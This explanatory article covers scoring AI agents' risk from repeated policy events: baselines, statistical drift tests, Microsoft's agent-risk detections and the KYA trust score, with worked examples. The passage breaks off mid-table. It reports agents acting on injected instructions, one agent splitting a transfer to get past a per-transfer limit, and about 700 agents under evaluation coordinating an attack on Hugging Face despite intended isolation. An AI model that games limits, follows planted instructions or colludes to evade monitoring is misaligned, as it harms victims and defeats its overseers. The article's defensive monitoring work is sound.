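# Scoring the risk of individual AI agents from repeated policy violations

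## What a per-agent risk score is and how it is used

A per-agent risk score is a number or level that an organisation assigns to a single AI agent and updates from that agent's record of blocked and flagged actions. The organisation uses the score to decide whether to leave the agent running, cut its access, or have a person examine it. An *agent* here is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools (it might query a database, send an email or issue a refund) and that has its own identity in the logs. A company with a thousand agents cannot pay people to read everything they do, so it uses the scores to choose which agents to review first.

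The record comes from *monitors*, which are the rules, classifiers or gates that decide whether an action counts as a policy event. A *policy event* is one logged occasion on which a monitor blocked or flagged something the agent did or produced. For example, a gate might refuse an agent's request for a payroll file, or a classifier might flag an outgoing message that contains a customer's bank details. A policy event does not prove fault, and it becomes a *confirmed violation* only when a reviewer judges it to be a real breach. A *false positive* is a flag, alarm or high score for an agent that has done nothing wrong. The *precision* of flags or alarms is the share that prove correct on review.

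### Why a rate can carry more information than an event

When a gate refuses an agent's request for a file, the log entry could look the same whatever the cause. The agent may have received a badly worded instruction, or an administrator may have changed the agent's permissions. The agent may also have read instructions that an attacker planted on a web page, or an attacker may have its credentials.

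Harmful work can also leave no entry in the record. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Willbanks (2026), in *What Makes Agent Activity Harder to Detect*, argues that an agent's individual actions often look expected, and that the risk appears in sequences, first-time actions and gradual changes in behaviour. Her employer, Exabeam, sells software that looks for such changes, so the argument also promotes its product, but the reasoning is sound without it.

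In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents, Agent A handles 500 tasks a day and triggers 2 policy events a day. *Exposure* is the amount of work over which events are counted, measured here in tasks. Dividing events by exposure gives Agent A a rate of 4 events per 1,000 tasks. Some weeks later, Agent A triggers 4 events a day. If it still handles 500 tasks a day, its rate has doubled to 8 per 1,000. If its workload has also doubled, its rate is still 4 per 1,000, and the extra events need no explanation beyond the larger workload.

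One day with 4 events would not show that Agent A's rate had doubled. If its events arrive independently at a steady average of 2 a day, it will produce 4 or more by chance on about one day in seven. In a fleet of 1,000 such agents, roughly 140 would do so on any given day. A full week at double the usual rate is stronger evidence, because an agent that averages 14 events a week would produce 28 or more by chance in fewer than one week in a thousand.

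Such a change is called *drift*, meaning a lasting change in an agent's event rate or mix of events, whatever the cause. Agent A's rate could double because someone stole its credentials, because its developer moved it to a new model, or because the security team tightened a rule while the agent's behavior stayed the same. Drift is a reason to investigate, but there is little evidence that it also predicts serious harm. The case for using it rests mostly on plausibility and on analogy with older security tools.

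### The monitoring loop

Scoring is a loop that starts with the log. For each policy event, the company needs at least the agent's identity, the time, the rule that fired and the action that triggered it. It also needs the agent's exposure, meaning the total number of tasks it attempted. This is easy to forget because a security log typically records refusals but not the thousands of tasks that went through without one.

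The company uses this log to estimate a *baseline*, the rate of policy events per unit of exposure when the agent behaves as usual. Agent A had 60 events over 15,000 tasks in thirty ordinary days, so its estimated baseline is 4 events per 1,000 tasks. The company then tests for drift by comparing recent counts with the counts expected from the baseline, and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

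An agent's *risk score* is a number or level that determines how the company treats it. The score changes in response to events and drift. Some systems instead keep a *trust score*, which a violation lowers rather than raises. Published formulas differ in how they weigh severity, repetition and the passage of time.

A new score sets a new *review interval*, the time or amount of work between two human examinations of the agent. Agent A might have been reviewed once a month. Now that its rate has doubled, the company might move the next review up to tomorrow.

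The company uses the reviewer's verdict to keep later scores reliable. Suppose the reviewer opens Agent A's 28 events from the past week and finds that most come from a tightened rule that now blocks an ordinary type of attachment. The company can repair the rule, or accept it and *re-baseline* the agent, which means starting a new baseline after a deliberate change to the agent, its tasks or its monitor. If the reviewer instead finds that Agent A has been following instructions hidden in a supplier's web page, those events become confirmed violations and the score should stay up. The company must also keep that week out of the baseline. Otherwise 8 per 1,000 will gradually become the normal rate, and the next attack of the same size will raise no alarm.

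If all 1,000 agents resembled Agent A, the fleet would generate 2,000 policy events a day. Reading them at three minutes each would take 100 hours a day.

### From employees and service accounts to agents

Security teams scored people this way before they scored agents. In behaviour analytics, software establishes what an account normally does and raises a score when the account departs from it. One example is Insider Risk Management, part of Microsoft's Purview compliance suite. In an example that Microsoft gives for human users, an administrator sets thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 SharePoint file events a day, and each threshold crossed raises the risk score and the severity of the alert. Optional "boosters" raise the score further when activity exceeds the user's daily norm, or when an earlier case against the user was confirmed as a policy violation. A separate indicator compares a user's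 outbound data over 30 days with the norm for the organisation or for a peer group. The software builds peer groups from job titles, reporting lines and shared files.

The same scheme came to cover service accounts, the identities that ordinary software uses to sign in. Microsoft's *servicePrincipalRiskDetection resource type* lists anomalous activity, suspicious sign-ins and leaked credentials among the risks for these accounts.

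An agent resembles both kinds of account but fits neither very well. It signs in like software, but its work varies from task to task, unlike that of a nightly backup job. It also works faster than a person, so a threshold of 30 events a day that makes sense for an accountant may be far too low for a busy agent. This is one reason to count events per task and to compare an agent with its own past behavior.

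### Microsoft Entra ID Protection for agents

Microsoft now sells a version of the loop. Entra is its identity service, the system that signs users and software in to company resources, and ID Protection is the part that looks for suspicious accounts. For agents that hold an identity on the Entra Agent ID platform, Microsoft says that the service determines a baseline of each agent's normal activity, monitors the agent for anomalies, and marks it as risky when it finds suspicious behaviour. Six detections can contribute:

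| Detection | What sets it off | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it does not usually access | The agent's own past |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | The agent's own past |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach a resource for which it has no authorisation | A refusal |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom the service already rates as risky | The user's score |
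| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirms that an attacker controls the agent | A human verdict |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | The agent's activity matches known attack patterns | Outside information |

Apart from the administrator's verdict and the threat intelligence, everything on the list concerns signing in and reaching resources, which is narrower than the phrase "risky agent" suggests. An agent that keeps breaking a company rule about what it may promise customers does not trigger the baseline detections if it uses its own credentials and its usual systems.

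All six detections are "offline", Microsoft's term for detections that the service calculates after the sign-in. They can take up to 48 hours to appear in Microsoft's reports, and Agent A would complete 1,000 tasks in that time. So none of them stops an action as it happens. At best, a detection leads to a refusal the next time the agent asks for access.

The service rates risk as low, medium or high by how confident Microsoft is that an account is compromised. On the same Microsoft page, which is mainly about human accounts, high means that the company is highly confident of a compromise, medium means one or more moderately severe anomalies with less confidence, and low means that anomalies are present but the evidence is weaker still. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* likewise defines agent risk as the likelihood that the agent is compromised. A high level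 therefore does not measure how much damage an agent could do or how many rules it has broken. Microsoft says that machine-learning algorithms produce the levels, but as of late 2026 it does not publish the scoring formula. Customers can see the type of each detection and a short explanation of it, but they cannot recompute the level. Microsoft's overview of the detections does not report their precision.

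An administrator who has investigated a flagged agent can confirm the compromise, which sets the risk level to high, or disable the agent. The administrator can also close the case with one of two verdicts that are easy to confuse. "Confirm safe" is for false positives. It sets the level to none and trains the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" closes the case, but the system continues to flag such activity. If Agent A's owner assigns it month-end reports and it begins to query a finance database, "confirm safe" fits because the access is legitimate and will recur. If the security team runs a load test that makes Agent A sign in hundreds of times in an hour, the team should dismiss the risk, because the detection was correct even though the cause was harmless, and the team would still want to hear about the next spike. Choosing "confirm safe" would train the system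 to overlook a pattern that an attacker might also produce.

Microsoft keeps agent risk detections for up to 90 days. Anyone checking whether an agent shows the same weakness every six months has to export the data and store it themselves.

Scoring and blocking are separate, and a company can have one without the other. Conditional Access, the Entra feature that grants or refuses access according to rules an administrator writes, does the blocking. For an agent's own identity, agent risk is the only condition available and a block is the only response. A person with a suspicious sign-in can answer a second-factor prompt or change a password, whereas an agent has no interactive way to clear itself. Microsoft supplies a template that blocks agents at the high level, and recommends starting it in report-only mode, which shows what the rule would have done without enforcing it. Microsoft's *Enable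 ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*, a workshop guide, warns that without such a policy a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely, even after the service has flagged it. The guide also mentions a Microsoft-managed policy that blocks high-risk agents automatically, and tells customers to verify that it is on. It says legitimate agents are unaffected but offers no data to support this. Agent A is legitimate, but its month-end reports are anomalous behavior, so a strict enough policy could block it.

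When an agent works on behalf of a signed-in user, Conditional Access evaluates the user, so a policy aimed at agent identities does not apply. If a company's agents mostly work this way, the agent policy could cover little of their traffic. Agents that have full user accounts, with mailboxes and calendars, need a parallel policy.

Microsoft's Agent ID platform became generally available in April 2026, according to devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a repost of Microsoft's release note. In June the agent detections and the agent-risk condition were still labelled as previews, and Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) scheduled the plans' general availability for early July to early August. On 6 July Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) found it unclear whether the detections were fully enabled, and quoted Microsoft's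 statement that all of them were offline. Datadog may have misread "offline", given what Microsoft means by the word, but its uncertainty shows how little an outside security team could establish. By late 2026 a policy guide on Microsoft's Azure China site no longer marked the option to target agents as a preview. By then, risk-based blocking required either the Microsoft 365 E7 bundle or an Agent 365 licence plus a premium Entra or Microsoft 365 plan.

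### Microsoft Purview's Risky Agents policy

Purview comes closer to scoring policy events themselves. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) announced a Risky Agents policy that the company deploys automatically for every agent on Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, its two platforms for building agents. Administrators can tune or delete the policy, which raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds. Its indicators include risky prompts, sensitive content in responses, access to sensitive SharePoint files and visits to risky websites. Microsoft (2026) told a customer in May 2026 that the software compares these signals with the policy's indicators and with behavioural baselines, then combines them into a score and a level. Microsoft has not published this formula either. After several postponements, Microsoft (2026) scheduled general availability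 for mid-June to the end of July, for customers with Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7.

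## Choosing which events to count and which agent to charge them to

Microsoft decides for its customers which detections feed an agent's risk level. A company that builds its own score has to choose for itself, and KYA ("Know Your Agents"), an open-source governance package, is a convenient starting point because its code and weights are public. The package keeps a trust score for every agent, human user and service account (Quadri, 2026). The score starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and KYA deducts points for six kinds of runtime misbehaviour. An agent that drops below 15 falls into the lowest band, "blocked".

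The points below come from Quadri's paper, except the figure for policy violations, which comes from the *veldt-kya* package's page on PyPI, the public Python index. The last column gives hypothetical causes outside the agent.

| Signal | What sets it off | Points lost | A possible cause outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused tool permission | The user behind the call lacks a role that the tool requires | 2 | A junior employee asked for something only managers may do |
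| Out-of-scope tool call | The agent calls a tool that is not on its approved list | 3 | Nobody updated the list |
| Blocked action | A gate vetoes an action on safety, privacy or policy grounds | 2 | The gate was waiting for a confirmation |
| Cross-tenant attempt | A call names a customer account outside the agent's scope | 15 | Another system passed on the wrong account |
| Data leak | A classifier finds data in the output that the agent may not release | 10 | The classifier took an invoice number for a bank account |
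| Policy violation | Harmful output, a failure to refuse, or an injected instruction that worked | 7 | The agent quoted harmful text in order to report it |

A refused permission reflects the user as much as the agent. KYA checks the roles of the person behind the call, so the same agent will be refused more often when junior staff use it. Quadri calls the out-of-scope call the strongest single signal and reads it as intent to act outside the agent's remit. The signal is strong if the approved list is current, but "intent" goes too far, since a model can call a tool simply because its instructions mention it. The largest deduction is for cross-tenant attempts, which Quadri says typically come from an injected instruction (text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads) or from a compromised system upstream. A large deduction for these attempts makes sense if the score measures danger,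 but less so if people treat it as a measure of blame.

How strongly a blocked action indicates a violation depends on the guard that blocked it. *TACT-Bench* (2026) ran six AI assistants through 1,242 harmless episodes under each of two guards, then compared the blocked calls with the calls that each task authorised. One guard blocked 32 calls, none of them authorised. The other blocked 374, of which 322 (86%) were authorised. Of those 322, 175 went through later, after a step such as an explicit confirmation, and 147 were never approved. A company that used the second guard and counted every block against the agent would mostly be penalising authorised work.

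A real violation can happen without bad intent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on requests that looked acceptable but broke an organisation's policy because of a fact missing from the model's context. Reviewers judged all 600 traces by hand and found that each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. Such events belong in the log, but the remedy is to supply the missing fact, which a low trust score does not do.

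### Attempts, breaches and attacks

A working gate stops agents from completing breaches, so a company that counts only completed breaches learns little about its agents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured an attempt rate in a simulated environment that blocked prohibited calls, and an effect rate in another that let them take effect. With the blocks on, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited calls at a rate of 82% in 100 runs of the paper's complex scenarios.

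A log of blocked attempts can miss completed breaches, as one example from that paper shows. The limit per transfer was $1,000, and the task called for $2,000. With the blocks on, the agent tried to send the full amount and the environment stopped it. With the blocks off, it sent $1,000 twice. A gate that checks each transfer against the limit would log the $2,000 attempt, which moved no money, but let through the two $1,000 transfers that evaded the limit. Completed breaches therefore have to be recorded another way, such as through an audit or a customer's complaint.

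Benchmarks often count attempts. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) counts an unauthorised operation as soon as the agent submits it, even if it is later blocked. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts every operation that matches one of its detectors, whether it succeeds, fails or is blocked, and warns that the count does not establish successful access or malicious intent. For a per-agent score, attempts are better for detecting a change in the agent, because they depend less on how well the gate was working at the time. Completed breaches are a better measure of damage. The log needs an outcome field so that reviewers can tell which attempts succeeded.

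An attack that the agent resists should not count against it. *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate computers, treats hostile text on the screen as a violation only if the agent acts on it. KYA comes close to this rule, since Quadri records attempted injections separately from successful ones and gives them less weight, partly because the detector produces more false positives. But on the package page, the agent still loses 1 point for a "received attack", with a note that it may have refused. Refusing seven attacks would then lower its score as much as one policy violation, and an agent whose job includes reading email from strangers would lose trust even if it refused every attack.

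The number of attacks is still worth recording as a denominator. Suppose a customer-service agent receives 200 injected instructions and follows 1, while an internal agent receives 4 and follows 2. The internal agent is far easier to hijack, even though it was attacked much less often.

A user can also be the source of the event. Snowflake, a data-platform company, separates agents that exceed a legitimate objective from users who steer an agent towards a harmful one. In a three-week internal trial, its detection software analysed about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems. The software at first found risky activity for every participating user, but it raised no alerts once it took the authorised scope of the testing into account. Snowflake reported these results itself. Without a record of the user and the assignment, a risk score would have counted all of that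 activity against the agents.

### Severity and duplicates

KYA sets severity by the type of event, so refused requests for the payroll file and the canteen menu both count for 2 points. Quadri acknowledges that KYA's weights rest on expert judgement and that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. A company could instead grade each event by what the action would have reached, which takes more work but distinguishes the payroll file from the menu. The company should also keep a separate count for each type of event. *RecreationWorld* found that one model, GLM-5.3, led in all four categories of attempt, but by different margins, which a single total would have hidden.

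Severity weights do more harm than good if the log counts the same act several times. In Quadri's walk-through, a loan-review agent reads a planted instruction and tries to call a tool that exports applicants' data. The log records that single call as a refused permission, a policy violation and an out-of-scope call, which add up to 12 points. KYA also has a runtime risk score that is higher for several kinds of misbehaviour than for one kind repeated, so one call with three log entries looks like a broad pattern.

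Retries are the more common problem. Agent A normally has 2 policy events in 500 tasks. Suppose that today one task produces a single event, and in another the agent asks 20 times for a file it isn't allowed to open. That makes 21 events, and the rate rises from 4 to 42 per 1,000 tasks. With KYA's published weights, 20 refused permissions would take a new agent from 50 points to 10, inside the "blocked" band, if it had no time to recover. If the company instead counts tasks with at least one event, Agent A has 2 today, as usual.

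Counting per incident goes a step further and groups tasks that fail for the same reason. If an administrator removes a permission in the morning and 60 tasks then run into it, the three methods give very different totals:

| What the company counts | One stuck task, 20 tries | One removed permission, 60 tasks, 20 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 20 | 1,200 |
| Tasks with an event | 1 | 60 |
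| Incidents | 1 | 1 |

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much retries can distort a real log. The researchers ran 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks under restrictions modelled on corporate security rules, and counted each denied operation. Under the strictest rules, a third of the trials (675 of 2,051) had at least one denial. Trials that hit the network restriction logged 10.5 denials on average, against 1.4 for trials that hit the limits on administrator privileges. Network denials made up 90.5% of all denials, but their share falls to 53% when each trial is counted once for each kind of restriction it hit.

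The researchers did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents saw them as ordinary runtime errors. A programmer would also try again after an error.

A sensible approach is to merge events that have the same agent, task, rule and target, and to store the number of tries with the merged event. The target matters because 20 requests for one file suggest a stuck task, while 20 requests for 20 payroll files could mean the agent is searching through payroll data. Grouping events into incidents is harder to automate because someone has to decide whether two failures share a cause, and a wrong guess can cause an attack to be recorded as part of a known fault. Many companies would do better to count tasks and let reviewers group them into incidents.

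*RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, reduces the number of repeat events it generates. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. When a call would exceed a behavioural threshold, such as a total number of tool calls, it holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. With a starting threshold of 20 calls, an agent that went on to make 60 would trigger 3 holds, at its 21st, 31st and 46th calls. A fixed threshold that flagged every call after the 20th would produce 40 flags. Raising the threshold complicates scoring because the monitor becomes less sensitive during a run, so a late hold marks a bigger excess than an early one. Holds and blocks also need separate labels in the log, since a held call has broken no explicit rule.

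### Exposure

KYA counts signals within a window, 24 hours by default, and does not divide by the amount of work an agent does. It takes the logarithm of each count, which reduces the penalty for being busy but does not remove it. An agent with 20 events of one kind gets about 2.8 times the risk points of an agent with 2, instead of ten times.

Three hypothetical agents, all running around the clock, show what different denominators do:

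| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 500 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Tool calls a day | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Policy events a day | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Events per 1,000 tasks | 4 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Events per 1,000 tool calls | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Events per hour | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

Agent C has the most violations of the three agents in total and per hour, but the fewest per task and per call. Agent B has ten times as many violations per task as Agent A but the same number per call, because its tasks are ten times as long and each one gives it more chances to break a rule.

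Tasks are the easiest denominator to explain, and they work well when an agent's tasks are similar in size. A company that uses them should count attempted tasks, not only completed ones, because a block can cause a task to fail. Tool calls are fairer when task length varies, but an agent that makes many trivial calls will look safer than it is, and retries add to both the numerator and the denominator. Hours suit an agent that watches a system continuously and has no clear tasks, although an idle hour counts as much as a busy one.

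*AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a violation rate per task, (1/N) Σ qᵢ, where N is the number of tasks and qᵢ records a violation in task i. It also gives a rate of human interventions per step, Σ Hᵢ / Σ Tᵢ, where Hᵢ is the number of interventions in task i and Tᵢ the number of steps. The second formula adds up interventions and steps across all tasks before dividing. If one task has 2 interventions in 10 steps and another has 2 in 190, the result is 4 in 200, or 2 per 100 steps. Averaging the two tasks' separate rates would give 10.5 per 100 steps, because the short task would count as much as the long one.

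No denominator corrects for the difficulty of the work. Davidovich and colleagues sorted their tasks by whether the standard solution still worked under the strictest rules. Denials occurred in 14.4% of trials where it did, 51.6% where it failed but another permitted route existed, and 67.8% where the rules made the task impossible. Five tasks accounted for half of all denials. An agent that moves from tasks where the standard solution works to impossible ones could log several times as many events even if the agent itself hasn't changed, so the log should record the type of task along with the count.

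### What counts as one agent

The usual unit is the deployed agent, one configuration that runs under one identity for weeks or months, which is long enough to collect the events needed to estimate a rate. But the agent behind the identity can change. Quadri identifies versions with a hash, a short fingerprint that KYA computes from 18 fields of the agent's definition, including the model, the instructions and the list of tools. Changing one character produces a new version. The hash does not detect when a provider changes the model but keeps its name.

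A model's name alone is too coarse to identify an agent. Davidovich and colleagues score a model together with its harness, the program that supplies the model with tools and instructions. With no restrictions in force, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build. These figures measure success, not violations, but such a large change in behaviour probably affects the rate of denials too. But starting a new record after every minor edit would leave most agents with almost no history. It seems better to store the version with each event, keep one continuous record, and start again only after a change that could plausibly affect the rate.

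A session usually has too few tasks to estimate an event rate. At 4 events per 1,000 tasks, a session of 50 tasks has an expected count of 0.2, and about 82% of such sessions would have no events. Sessions are better for judging whether a particular sequence of actions was dangerous. Snowflake's software uses them this way, examining about 18,000 multi-step runs a day and flagging fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36.

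Shared identities cause the opposite problem. If ten agents like Agent A sign in through one service account, the account logs about 20 events a day. When one agent's rate doubles, the total rises to about 22, which is well within ordinary variation. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), a software company's security chief describes a related difficulty, using the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it, particularly when the agent existed for one job or ran several layers inside another process. Each agent needs its own identity before it starts work, because no scoring rule can correct for a missing one afterwards.

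### Charging sub-agents' events to an orchestrator

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other agents, called sub-agents. When a sub-agent triggers one of KYA's signals, the package tags the event with the orchestrator's identity. Under Quadri's stated rule, only the orchestrator loses points. But in his walk-through, when the loan-review agent makes its forbidden call, KYA debits both that agent and the triage agent that called it. Anyone who installs the package should test which it does.

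The rule addresses attacks that enter through a minor agent and spread to a more powerful one. In Quadri's scenario, an attacker controls the sub-agent that checks documents and uses it to influence the orchestrator, whose own log stays clean. He rebuilt a published attack of this kind against a simulated loan-processing team. The orchestrators triggered no signals without KYA's attribution. With it, an orchestrator entered the "risky" band after 4 out-of-scope calls and the "blocked" band after 12.

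Those figures follow from the weights, since 12 calls at 3 points each reduce 50 to 14, so the test shows that the bookkeeping works. Quadri also reports a control run in which clean sub-agents caused no false positives. However, he constructed all of these cases, so they cannot show how the rule would treat a large, healthy team in daily use.

Other reasons to charge the orchestrator are that it chose the sub-agents, wrote their instructions, and usually outlasts them. If violations are charged only to sub-agents, and each sub-agent exists for one job, none will build up a record, and an orchestrator that habitually assigns forbidden work will have a clean record.

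The main objection is that the rule can point reviewers at the wrong agent. In Quadri's scenario the attacker controls the document checker, yet a strict reading of the rule leaves the document checker's record clean. If ten orchestrators share a faulty sub-agent, each orchestrator's record shows about a tenth of the events and the sub-agent's record shows none. The rule also penalises delegation. Suppose an orchestrator splits 50 tasks a day into 500 sub-tasks, and its sub-agents log 4 events per 1,000 sub-tasks. The rule then charges the orchestrator with 2 events a day, which over its own 50 tasks is a rate of 40 per 1,000, ten times that of the agents that did the work. If the orchestrator is charged with the events, the sub-tasks must also count towards its exposure.

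The objections to charging only the orchestrator are stronger than the objections to charging it along with the agent that acted. A company can record which agent acted and which delegated, keep a separate rate for each role, and count the event once in the fleet's total. A high rate when acting suggests that the agent is faulty or compromised, while a high rate when delegating, spread across many sub-agents, suggests bad instructions.

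### Scoring a group as well as its members

This kind of attribution relies on a record that one agent called another, but agents can act together without such a record. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated although OpenAI meant them to be isolated. About 700 of them went on to join the attack. The agents divided the work among themselves, so no single agent's record could show the scale of the attack.

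A group score adds up events and exposure across agents that share something, such as a model, a tool or a batch of work. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 agents in the hypothetical fleet each log one extra event on the same day, going from 2 events to 3. An agent that averages 2 will log 3 or more by chance on about one day in three, so none of them would stand out. But the fleet's total would rise from 2,000 to 2,700. If the agents' events were independent, chance alone would rarely move that total by more than about 130.

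Events from different agents are often not independent. A tightened rule affects every agent at once and raises the total just as a coordinated attack would, so the first check after a group alarm is whether anything changed for all of them at the same time. If only 20 agents act together and each adds one event, the fleet's total rises by 20 and nobody will notice. If the company happens to be totaling those 20 agents separately, it will see their count go from 40 to 60, an increase that chance would produce on fewer than one day in 300.

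## Estimating an agent's baseline rate

A jump from 40 events to 60 is informative only if the company knows that 40 is the agent's usual count, which the baseline provides. To estimate the baseline, the company chooses a window of past work, a group of similar agents for comparison, and an estimator, which is the formula that turns counts into a rate. The company must also decide when the baseline may change, which causes more problems than the arithmetic.

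In a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, 46% of security professionals said they were not at all effective at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. IT Brew, which dates the report to November, puts the share who struggled to define normal at 43.6%, from a sample of 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Yet about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security. So few answers fell in between that respondents may have understood the question differently. These ratings are also self-assessments, collected by a vendor that benefits if companies feel unprepared. About half of the respondents reported baselines for agents, against 76% for staff sign-ins, and this plainer finding may be more useful.

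### The Poisson model and the window

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that events arrive independently and at a steady rate. If an agent has a rate of λ events per task and does E tasks, its expected count is μ = λE, and the probability of exactly n events is

P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

For Agent A, which averages 2 events a day, this gives a 14% chance of a day with no events, a 27% chance of exactly 2, and about a 1 in 900 chance of 8 or more.

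Under this model, the best estimate of the rate is events divided by exposure. The variance of the count equals its mean, so a count of n has a random error of about √n, and a company needs four times as many events to halve the relative error. The table shows the resulting uncertainty for Agent A and for a less active agent that does 50 tasks a day. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

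| Window | Tasks | Events | Events per 1,000 tasks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, 1 week | 3,500 | 14 | 4.0 | 2.2 to 6.7 |
| Agent A, 2 weeks | 7,000 | 28 | 4.0 | 2.7 to 5.8 |
| Agent A, 4 weeks | 14,000 | 56 | 4.0 | 3.0 to 5.2 |
| Quiet agent, 4 weeks | 1,400 | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of data for each agent, but offers no data to support that range. Its advice also concerns measures such as which tools an agent chooses and how often it hands work to a person. Every task yields some information about tool choice, whereas Agent A triggers a policy event on about 4 tasks in 1,000, so two weeks would give 7,000 tasks' worth of tool choices but only 28 policy events. For a busy agent, AWS's range looks about right. For the quiet agent, four weeks of data could not distinguish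 a rate of 2 from a rate of 8, so it makes more sense to set the window by the number of events than by the calendar.

Long windows include work the agent no longer does, while short ones miss work that is rare but legitimate. Help Net Security quotes a healthcare security leader whose authorised users might sign in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year. An agent that prepares year-end accounts would look just as unusual compared with any four-week window.

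Public health agencies have faced these choices for decades, because they also watch thousands of small counts for unusual rises. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* tried baselines of 7, 14 and 28 days on New York City's emergency-department data and found that the length made little difference to the prediction error. Baseline length probably matters more for agents, because one agent produces far fewer policy events than a city's hospitals produce cases. The final method instead adopted two other changes, both of which carry over well to agents. It adjusted for the total number of visits, which is the equivalent of exposure, and raised the minimum standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.0.

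The minimum standard deviation matters for quiet agents. If an agent logs nothing for a week, its observed standard deviation is zero, so without a minimum, any event would be infinitely many standard deviations above the mean. The New York method raises an alert when a count is at least 3 standard deviations above the mean. For this agent, a single event raises an alert if the minimum is 0.2, because it is 5 standard deviations above the mean, but it takes 3 events if the minimum is 1.0.

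A moving window also needs a gap before the current period, because otherwise an ongoing incident raises the baseline it is measured against. Suppose Agent A's weekly count doubles from 14 to 28 and stays there. In the second week of the increase, the average of the four preceding weeks is 17.5, so the count is only 1.6 times the baseline. *FluBreaks* describes a variant of a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that skips the week before the current one and averages the four weeks before that. With that gap, the baseline is still 14 and the ratio is still 2. The increase starts to enter the baseline one week later.

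### Counts that vary more than the Poisson model allows

Counts are *overdispersed* when they vary more than the Poisson model allows. Two hypothetical agents, each with 28 events in 14 days, show the difference:

| Daily events | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3, 2, 0, 5, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 8, 1, 0, 2, 0, 7, 1, 0, 6, 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

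Both agents have the same baseline rate, but a day with 8 events should worry the first agent's owner much more than the second's. Policy events probably come in bursts, so a company should merge retries and divide event counts by exposure before choosing a model.

If the ratio of variance to mean stays well above 1 after that, the negative binomial distribution fits better. It has a second parameter, k, and its variance is μ + μ²/k, so a small k means bursty counts. In a fleet of 1,000 agents whose daily counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 8, this model predicts that about 53 agents a day will reach 8 or more events, while the Poisson model predicts about one.

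Overdispersion also makes the baseline less certain. Agent A's 60 events in 15,000 tasks give a 95% range of 3.1 to 5.1 per 1,000 if its events are independent. With a variance-to-mean ratio of 4, the range widens to about 2 to 6.

Two weeks of data are not enough to measure that ratio for one agent. An agent that follows the Poisson model exactly can easily show a ratio between 0.4 and 1.9 over 14 days. It is safer to estimate one ratio for a group of similar agents and use it for all of them.

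The evidence on which correction to use comes from disease surveillance, where *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* describes many data sets as overdispersed. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) compared two algorithms that differed only in how they set the upper limit for an ordinary week. One used the negative binomial and the other used a normal approximation with an enlarged variance, and they performed about equally well on weekly counts for more than 2,000 diseases. The choice may matter more for an agent with very few events. In the example above, a plain normal approximation puts the chance of 8 or more events at 2.6%, half the negative binomial figure.

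### New agents and the comparison group

A new agent's first few counts are mostly noise. If an agent logs 6 events in its first 500 tasks, its raw rate is 12 per 1,000 tasks, three times the fleet's average of 4. Its true rate might be that high, or the agent might have had an unlucky start.

A company can combine the agent's record with what it knows about other agents. It describes the spread of true rates across the fleet with a Gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities with shape a and rate b. The mean is a/b and the variance is a/b². If exposure is measured in thousands of tasks, a = 4 and b = 1 mean that the fleet averages 4 events per 1,000 tasks and about 95% of agents have true rates between 1.1 and 8.8 per 1,000. This curve is the *prior*, the company's estimate of a new agent's rate before it has seen the agent work.

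When the agent has logged n events in E thousand tasks, the updated distribution is again a Gamma, with shape a + n and rate b + E. The new estimate of the agent's rate is its mean:

estimate = (a + n) / (b + E)

After 500 tasks and 6 events, that is (4 + 6) / (1 + 0.5) = 10/1.5, or 6.7 per 1,000. If the agent keeps triggering 12 events per 1,000 tasks, the estimate rises towards 12:

| Tasks | Events | Raw rate | Weight on the agent's own record | Estimate | 95% range |
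|---|---|---|---|---|---|
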